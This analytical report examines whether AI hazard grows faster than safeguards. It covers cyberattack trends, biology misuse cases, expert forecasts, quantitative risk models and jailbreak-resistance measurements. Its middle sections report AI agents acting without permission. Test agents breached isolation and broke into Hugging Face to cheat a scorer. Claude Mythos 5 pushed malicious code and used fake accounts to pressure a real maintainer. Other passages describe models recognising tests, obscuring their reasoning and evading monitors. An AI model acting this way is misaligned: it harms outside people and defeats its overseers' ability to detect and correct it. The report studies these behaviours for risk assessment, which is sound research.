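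Better detection could also explain part of the rise in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC says the attack programs are "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, so investigators may be finding AI in a larger share of the attacks they examine. After months of warnings, companies may also be searching their systems more carefully and reporting more of what they find. But when attackers use AI quietly, for instance to plan an attack they carry out by hand, the attack usually won't be counted as AI-assisted.

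The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise even if the total number of attacks does not. If a gang that used to break into 20 companies a year by hand now breaks into the same number with an AI agent, AI-assisted attacks go up by 20 and total harm stays the same. The Japanese figures are more useful here because they cover all unauthorized access, with or without AI.

People can also easily blame AI for unrelated events. In mid-November, within days of the FBI's first alert, Microsoft 365 failed, American air traffic stopped for hours and several large US banks had problems. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking these outages to ARTEX, and officials had not attributed them to cyberattacks or AI. Johnson reports that AI does seem to have contributed indirectly to some recent outages, through defenders' rush to fix flaws it had found.

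Kobie (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, that some security companies could not keep up with a rise in attacks that they blamed on AI, while others did not share that view.

Even so, the rise in AI-assisted attacks is probably real. The NCSC, the FBI and CrowdStrike all identified AI agents in incidents, and the jump in Japan is too large to be ordinary variation. But there is no comparison group, so we don't know how much of the rise would have happened without AI.

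### Five cases in biology

There are no monthly counts of biological misuse like those for cyberattacks. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report includes five cases that involve biology. Such cases show that the concern is not purely theoretical, but they are very weak evidence about hazard.

A developer can see what a person asked a model but usually can't tell why. The same question about a virus might come from a student, a novelist, a vaccine researcher, someone testing the model's safeguards or someone planning an attack. People who intend harm have a strong incentive to invent a harmless purpose. Even an openly violent request may be a fantasy or a provocation.

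Success is just as hard to judge. Conversations do not show whether a user had a laboratory, obtained materials or tried anything. The trials with novices suggest that most people would fail at the practical work even with good advice. After a developer closes an account, it can no longer see whether the user gives up or switches to another model.

Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on cyberattacks. More sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other companies' products to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The same applies in biology, so the most worrying users may be the least likely to appear in a developer's report.

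Five cases are also too few to reveal a trend. Suppose Anthropic published every case it found and its next report, covering an equally long period, contained ten. If the underlying rate had not changed, the fifteen cases would still split at least that unevenly in favour of the later report about 15% of the time. A real increase in the number of cases found could also come from more users or better detection, even if the models were no more dangerous.

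### Three years without a catastrophe

No AI-assisted attack is known to have killed large numbers of people. It is harder to check whether one has crossed a threshold based on money. Under California's definition, damage of more than $1 billion is enough, and an attack on a shared supplier could cause that much without anyone noticing at first. If an attack affected 2,200 companies, as the one on KARTE did, an average loss of about $455,000 per company would reach the threshold. Investigators would then have to establish whether AI had contributed.

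If there has been no catastrophe in the past three years, the underlying rate could still be as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. This assumes that catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in three years is then e^(−3λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 1.0.

If the rate has been rising, the limit on today's rate is even weaker, because the earlier, safer years provide little evidence about the present.

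| How the rate changed over the three years | Highest current rate compatible with no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stayed constant | 1.0 a year |
| Doubled every year | 2.4 a year |
| Doubled every six months | 4.2 a year |
| Was near zero, then jumped three months ago | 12 a year |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Such events were rare in the long history before capable AI, so much lower rates are more plausible. But the table shows why a lack of recent events cannot rule out a recent jump in the rate. The figures also cover only the risk that remains after safeguards. If safeguards stopped 90% of the hazard throughout, the limits on the hazard itself would be ten times as high.

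The record is also too short to distinguish between lower rates that would call for very different policies. At a constant rate of one catastrophe every ten years, the probability of three years without one is 74%. At one every hundred years, it is 97%. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would now favour the lower one by only about 1.3 to one.

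## Harmful actions that models took on their own

The rise in cyberattacks came from people using AI as a tool. But in July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests broke into a real company and tried to attack a real software developer, though nobody had asked them to do either. The hazard from such behavior depends on how often models act harmfully without being asked and how much damage they do. Newer models misbehave less often in many tests, but they could do more damage when they misbehave.

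### Frequency and damage

Suppose an AI agent does something harmful that nobody requested in one of every 1,000 long tasks, causing $10,000 of damage on average. The expected damage is $10 per task. If the next model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises to $15 per task. The developer could truthfully say that the new model misbehaves less often, even though the hazard is 50% higher.

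Hazard is frequency multiplied by damage, so its elasticity is the sum of their elasticities. If the time horizon doubled between these two models, the elasticity of frequency is −1 and that of damage is about 1.6, so the elasticity of hazard is about 0.6.

The example uses average damage, but the number of catastrophes can change by a different factor. Suppose the share of incidents that cost more than some large amount D is proportional to D^(−a). Tripling the cost of every incident then multiplies the share above a fixed threshold, such as California's $1 billion, by 3^a. Suppose incidents also become half as frequent. If a is 1, catastrophes become 1.5 times as common, as in the example. If a is 2, they become 4.5 times as common, and if a is 0.5, they become slightly rarer. There have been too few incidents to estimate a.

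Harmful actions can become rarer but more damaging as models improve. Training can make a model follow instructions more reliably, while its growing skill makes the remaining lapses more serious. A weak model that tries to break into a server usually fails and does no damage. People also trust a well-behaved model with longer tasks and more access, so its lapses can do more damage. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model", meaning the one that most reliably acts as intended, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whom climbers hire to take them to more dangerous places.

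Greater capability can also raise or lower frequency. Models often cheat when they can't do a task properly. A more capable model can do more tasks properly, but people then give it harder ones. AISI counted attempts to cheat on its hacking tests and found that every model sometimes tried, with no clear trend by capability. AISI thinks a developer's training methods have a large effect. If so, frequency has no fixed elasticity with respect to capability, because a developer could halve or accidentally double it without changing what the model can do.

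### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on *ExploitGym*, the test built from known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and reached private database records and code.

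The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test, not to harm Hugging Face. *ExploitGym* estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, including by seeking information about it at Hugging Face. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for around 60. Another 30 or so mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

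The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. Many noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but kept using the access it had. Such restraint could make attacks less frequent and less damaging, but METR found that ethical concerns very rarely changed what the agents did.

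The attack required the agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a working company's systems and to pursue an indirect goal for days. They also divided up the work, shared files and developed rules for managing what they shared. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR thinks that by working together to cheat, the agents achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

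AISI had already seen a tendency to cheat in every model it analyzed. It describes one attempt that did no damage but could have succeeded if AISI's systems had been less secure. At Hugging Face, the same tendency led to a serious break-in because the agents were skilled enough to succeed. A test that recorded only whether a model tried to cheat would have given both cases the same result.

It's hard to say how frequent the behavior was, because the agents influenced one another. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One could also count the episode as a single event, since it grew from discoveries that a few agents made and the others copied.

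When agents share discoveries, the hazard could also rise sharply as a company runs more of them, even if the model stays the same. Suppose each agent has an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way into a system that all the others can then use. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with 100 agents and 86% with 20,000.

METR could not quantify the damage because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. The damage depended partly on luck. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped suddenly on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest.

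About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The episode is therefore better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often released models would do it. METR also had to rely heavily on Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts.

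### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month, AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people who use it. It submitted malicious code to a real person's project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

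Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. If these counts cover the same runs, the other models did so in 1 of 79, so models given the same task can differ greatly in how often they take such actions.

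The rate of harmful actions also differs greatly between situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as those four. But only 9.2 million of these transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so Claude had little opportunity to attack a real system in most of them.

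Anthropic's rate of one in 47,000 is not directly comparable with AISI's nine in 43 for Mythos 5, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and AISI counted any unsanctioned action. All four of Anthropic's cases also came from tests by a single partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. We can learn little from a frequency without knowing what the model was trying to do and what it could access.

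Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the supply-chain attack in a simulation for AISI, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from a summary of the run made just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

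Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Even so, asking a model what would be harmful is a poor way to estimate how often it will cause harm.

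The models' written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often argued on weak grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

Bad arguments of this kind can also make harmful actions harder to detect, so the number of known incidents may understate how often they happen. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

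### Models that recognize a test

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replay. But its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and models that show this awareness generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the tests.

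Comparing measured attack rates can mislead when one model suspects a test more often than another. Suppose an older and a newer model both attack 40% of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the older model suspects a test in 10% of runs and the newer one in 80%, their measured attack rates are 36% and 8%. The newer model looks more than four times as safe, but both would attack 40% of the time in a real situation that neither mistook for a test.

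Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions a test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The remaining runs may also be unusual, for example because the newer model overlooks only the most realistic tests.

Recognizing a simulation might make some models more willing to attack, while suspecting an alignment test makes them less willing. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the target was simulated. Models therefore don't necessarily all behave worse in real use than in tests. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognized the simulation too often for the researchers to trust the results.

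### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that Sol, without safeguards, overstepped those limits 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior and about the same number for milder misbehavior.

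By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 in simulated hacking tests. Astra made them in up to 12% of runs when the instructions left it unclear whether using the internet was allowed. AISI had turned off Astra's hacking filters, so this is evidence about hazard, not residual risk.

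Both results could be correct. OpenAI modelled its test on one incident, and training that prevents a repeat of that incident may not work as well in other situations. Clear rules also seem to help. The software company MindStudio gives a second-hand figure of 2 out-of-scope runs in 500 when testers had forbidden such actions more explicitly. But even at that rate of 0.4%, about 80 agents in a batch of 20,000 would go out of scope, and a few agents were enough to start the attack on Hugging Face.

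A score of 0% does not rule out such a rate either. At 95% confidence, 100 independent runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The models' ability to recognize tests makes the comparison even harder. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being evaluated, and OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and includes less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

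If monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade, so weaker detection probably isn't the main reason for the drop in flags. But the drop is weaker evidence of better behavior than it would be if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

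Potential damage has more clearly increased. OpenAI found that Sol could discover flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended system by itself, which Astra could do. But such tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. A model might do much less damage when it misbehaves in pursuit of something else, such as a better test score.

None of these investigations measured the damage per event on a scale that allows comparison between models, and it's unclear whether anyone has. AISI counted attacks, and OpenAI graded flags by how seriously the model had misbehaved. One possible scale is the money lost in a simulation. Anthropic has already used this to compare how much models could steal on request, but researchers would have to apply it to harmful actions that models took unprompted.

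Without such a measurement, we can't tell whether Astra is more hazardous than Sol in this respect. If Astra seriously misbehaves half as often as Sol but does three times the damage each time, it is 50% more hazardous. If the fall OpenAI reported, from 48% to almost zero, also applies in real use, the hazard probably fell, because the damage per event would have to grow enormously to offset that. If AISI's simulations better reflect real use, both the frequency and the potential damage rose.

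Tests of sabotage also give mixed results. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6. A newer model can therefore be more likely to continue something harmful even if it is no more likely to start it. This would be especially concerning where agents take over work from one another, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

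According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically log harmful actions by their agents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. If companies also recorded how many tasks each model attempted, what it could access and how much damage it did, researchers could estimate separately how often successive models take harmful actions and how much damage those actions do.

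## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, some researchers have asked experts how likely one would be if AI had a particular ability. Others split an attack into parts, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, then estimate each part and multiply the results. In most of these estimates, severe harm becomes several times more likely once AI has the ability. They show much less clearly whether the rise would be gradual or sudden.

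### A fivefold rise in the forecast risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

The researchers then described 13 abilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked for the risk in each case. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, a fivefold increase. The experts forecast similar increases for some of the other abilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

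Most participants expected that AI would not match that team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Experts also estimated how much safeguards would help in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives a median risk of 1.25% in that case. The risk falls to 0.4% if developers keep their models' files private and protect against jailbreaks, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Compared with the 0.3% baseline, AI then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk instead of 0.95, which would be a leak share of about 11%. The true share could be higher, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI,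 which may account for part of the drop.

Oddly, the median expert considered a high score on a virology test slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. The difference is small, and an AI that matched top virologists might have other dangerous abilities too. But the ordering suggests that the experts did not rate the danger of each ability precisely, so their answers can't simply be plotted as a curve of risk against capability.

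It's also unclear how o3's result should change the forecast. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 has already risen fivefold. But experts who expected this result in the 2030s may have imagined a far more capable AI than o3. They might reasonably conclude from a 2025 model's success that the test meant less than they had thought.

### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

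A later survey by the same institute fits that explanation. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, conducted at least four months after o3 had matched the virology team. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. However, the participants were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's result or may have expected safeguards to offset it. The question was also slightly broader because it included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion.

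A quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. This disagreement is much larger than the fivefold effect of AI in the first survey.

They also predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. Most expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were so small that the difference between virologists and superforecasters could be luck. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

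Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written test, and they expected it to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. Raising every forecast of harm to correct for the first error would have made the second larger.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be given different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The answers give three points on a curve, which is more than most forecasts of catastrophe provide.

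| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Risk rises almost linearly with novices' success rate. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.020 points of risk between the first two rows and 0.024 between the last two. We would expect this pattern if about 0.2 points of the risk came from other sources, such as laboratory accidents, and the rest were proportional to the success rate.

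This is some evidence that experts expect a smooth rise, but the line relates risk to people's success rather than to model capability. If one new generation of models raised novices' success from 5% to 50%, the risk would more than quadruple. The forecasters expected a much smaller increase, with median predictions for repeats of the trial of 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030. On the same line, that would raise the risk only to about 0.4%.

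### From a test score to a sum of money

The research group SaferAI has built models that link test scores to the damage from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios. In one of them, a gang of about ten criminals gets into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. SaferAI estimates the damage in four steps:

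1. The researchers estimate the yearly damage without AI. Using crime reports and industry surveys, they assume that ten such gangs each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% of attacks succeed, and that a success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The product is about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as getting in, moving to other computers and encrypting files.
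2. They choose a test for each factor. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. SaferAI uses BountyBench for getting in, and Cybench for encrypting files because it includes cryptography problems.
3. They rank the problems by difficulty and ask experts to imagine an AI that can solve every problem up to a certain one. For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them.
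4. A computer turns the answers into probability distributions, picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. After 100,000 rounds, the results form a distribution of yearly damage.

Murray and colleagues, who describe the general method, encourage experts to consider what else an AI could probably do if it could solve a given problem. The experts therefore have to rely entirely on their judgment to infer what a test result implies about a real attack.

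This takes a lot of work. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert has to make 50 sets of estimates for one scenario. Nine human experts did so for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, with these results:

| Most likely value | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
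|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70 million | $0.76 million |
| Total damage per year | $103 million | $196 million |
| 90% range for total damage | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The most likely values of the factors don't multiply to the most likely totals, because the distributions are skewed. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the closeness of the $103 million figure to the $102 million baseline that the AI of late 2025 made no difference.

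Between the two columns, damage rises 3.4-fold at the bottom of the range, 1.9-fold at the most likely value and 1.7-fold at the top. The range describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year, so the $2.9 billion figure doesn't mean that one year in twenty would be that bad.

The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts gave similar estimates of the chance of success, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The choice between human and simulated experts can therefore matter more than the difference between the AI of late 2025 and one that solves both tests.

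The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, which can make an estimate look more certain than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the same problem for estimates of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% among language models and from 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers.

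Some of the simulated answers can't be right. The estimated risk was sometimes lower for an AI that could solve harder problems, even though by definition it could also solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce damage compared with no AI. This was partly because the simulated experts' estimates allowed for AI tools misleading attackers, and partly because their ranges were too narrow to include the most expensive outcomes.

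### Computer worms and engineered viruses

SaferAI's ransomware scenario adds up many attacks that each cost less than $1 million, far short of a catastrophe. SaferAI acknowledges that rare but enormous losses probably need a separate model. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organization GovAI, considers larger losses from worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write exploits as good as those of elite attackers. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled under the assumption that this ability was widely available, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

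In biology, the closest counterpart to SaferAI's work is the model by Righetti, in which coaching by AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. The model combines six quantities:

- the number of people in each group, such as science graduates
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
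- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

With AI coaching, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make the virus rises from 1% to 11%, and they become twice as likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The uncertainty in Righetti's estimate is much larger than the estimated effect of AI. The 90% range for the chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15%, the same as the central estimate without AI, to about 13%. The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than the estimate with AI or the one without it, because some mistakes change both by the same factor. For example, if Righetti's 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic should be 10%, both estimates halve and the ratio stays the same.

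Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. The ratio is similar to Righetti's, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures, which weakens the support it provides. The fivefold increase in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is also not fully independent, because Righetti was one of its authors.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out another biological model in which an attack succeeds only if every stage does. The paper concludes that even very large help with the stages that depend on information may not raise the chance of success substantially while the physical stages remain very hard. The absolute chance does stay low, but it can still grow several-fold. If attackers get all the information right 20% of the time and all the physical work right 1% of the time, they succeed 0.2% of the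 time. Perfect information would raise that to only 1%, but the hazard would be five times as high. The proportional increase would be small only if attackers already had nearly all the information they needed.

According to the paper, automated laboratories and better design tools could turn some physical obstacles into informational ones. In the same example, the chance of success could then rise by up to another factor of 100.

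*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates hazard from the instructions a model writes for making a biological weapon. It splits the instructions into steps, predicts each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar examples in a dataset, and multiplies the chances. To estimate how often people would try, it uses the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30. Because that number is the same for every model, the estimated hazard can rise only if the instructions improve. This leaves out growth in the number of capable people, which accounts for most of the increase in Righetti's model.

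### Why the estimates say little about shape

The worm survey, like Righetti's model, compares only two situations, so its results are equally consistent with a gradual rise in risk and a sudden jump. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts raised their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, but they did not have to estimate the risk if AI fell just short of the virologists' performance.

SaferAI's models cover more levels of capability, but the experts' assumptions determine the shape of their curves. When factors multiply, their elasticities add. If the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage per successful attack each have an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to capability, total damage has an elasticity of two, so four modest estimates produce a steep curve. If the experts slightly overestimated all four, the curve would be much too steep.

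A sudden jump in estimated damage can also come from the experts' opinions. For attacks on large power companies, the simulated experts argued that the AI of late 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve the whole test probably could. The model converts that opinion into a large rise in estimated damage, but the calculation adds no evidence that the opinion is right.

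SaferAI knows the order of difficulty of its test problems but not how much more capability each one requires, so nobody can calculate an elasticity from them. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be closer to real attacks, or the five problems SaferAI chose from it may only cover a wider range of difficulty.

SaferAI's models also hold defences fixed and treat the factors as largely separate. But companies would probably spend more on security as losses grew, which would flatten the curve. If attacks became more profitable, more criminals might join in, which would steepen it. Experts could account for both effects if researchers asked them for the total damage, but it would then be harder to see why they disagreed.

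SaferAI calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It defends the method mainly by arguing that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together, as the nuclear and aviation industries did over decades. It also points out that researchers can't run a realistic trial of a state attacking a weapons manufacturer, or test a model that doesn't exist yet.

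This is a good reason to publish estimates, and publishing them seems to help. Righetti put the biological model online so that readers can change any assumption and see the effect. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, participants' opinions moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, although some may have just followed the group.

Forecasts could provide better evidence about how hazard scales with capability if researchers asked the same experts about five or six levels of capability, spaced evenly on a scale such as the time horizon. The lowest levels would describe existing models, so researchers could check those answers against trials and recorded attacks before relying on the answers about higher levels.

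## How fast safeguards would have to improve

Nobody has measured the elasticity of hazard with respect to capability, and the experts' forecasts don't settle it. But for any assumed elasticity, we can calculate how quickly safeguards would have to improve to keep residual risk flat, and compare that with how quickly they have been improving.

### A year at AISI's rate of growth

The measure of capability here is the time horizon for hacking. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows about 5.9-fold in a year. Hazard then grows by a factor of 5.9 raised to the power of the elasticity, and the leak share has to shrink by the same factor to offset this. The table starts from an illustrative leak share of 10%.

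| Assumption | Growth in hazard | Leak share allowed after a year | Leak share must halve every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5 | 2.4× | 4.1% | 9.4 months |
| Elasticity 1 | 5.9× | 1.7% | 4.7 months |
| Elasticity 2 | 34× | 0.29% | 2.4 months |
| Elasticity 1, horizon doubles every 8 months | 2.8× | 3.5% | 8 months |
| Sudden tenfold step | 10× | 1.0%, from the day of release | – |

Safeguards that stop 98.3% of the hazard let through almost six times as much as safeguards that stop 99.7%. Each elasticity would require the same proportional cut in the leak share again the following year. After two years, the allowed leak share would be 0.29% at an elasticity of one and about one part in 12,000 at an elasticity of two.

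A sudden jump in hazard would compound any gradual growth. If hazard grew 5.9-fold over the year and also jumped tenfold with one release, the leak share would have to fall to 0.17% by the end of the year.

All these elasticities are assumptions. Successes on *ExploitGym* and Japan's breach reports before October both gave elasticities of around one, but neither is a count of catastrophes. The calculation also applies only to hacking, because biology test scores have no natural unit and so provide no comparable growth rate.

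### Evidence of stronger safeguards

The largest measured improvement comes from AISI, whose experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. At an elasticity of one, hazard would grow only 2.4-fold over six months, so safeguards would have improved much faster than hazard grew if the leak share had fallen as much as the effort rose.

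AISI doesn't name the two systems. If they came from different companies, part of the gap could reflect how much each company cared about safeguards, rather than progress over time. AISI found large differences even among recent releases. Some could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. Progress was also much more limited outside biology.

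Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which participants tried to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The successful answers contained about 70% as many of the expected details as answers from a model without safeguards, though the shortfall is probably largely because participants moved on once an answer passed.

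The contest tested an earlier version of the classifiers than the one Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust.

In the same report, Anthropic also tested an older system and its release candidate against the same collection of attacks from outside testers. The older system blocked 93.1% and the newer one 98.3%, so the share that got through fell about fourfold, from 6.9% to 1.7%. An equal fall in the leak share would offset nine and a half months of hazard growth, assuming an elasticity of one.

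Anthropic also trained a classifier on variations of attacks it had already seen. The success rate of a later batch of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, a 20-fold cut. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deployment could take days. But the later attackers had not faced the new classifier, so they could not adapt to it. Ordinary users also faced more false alarms, which rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on some general biology questions. A developer can always reduce the leak share by blocking more, but eventually the model stops being useful to biologists.

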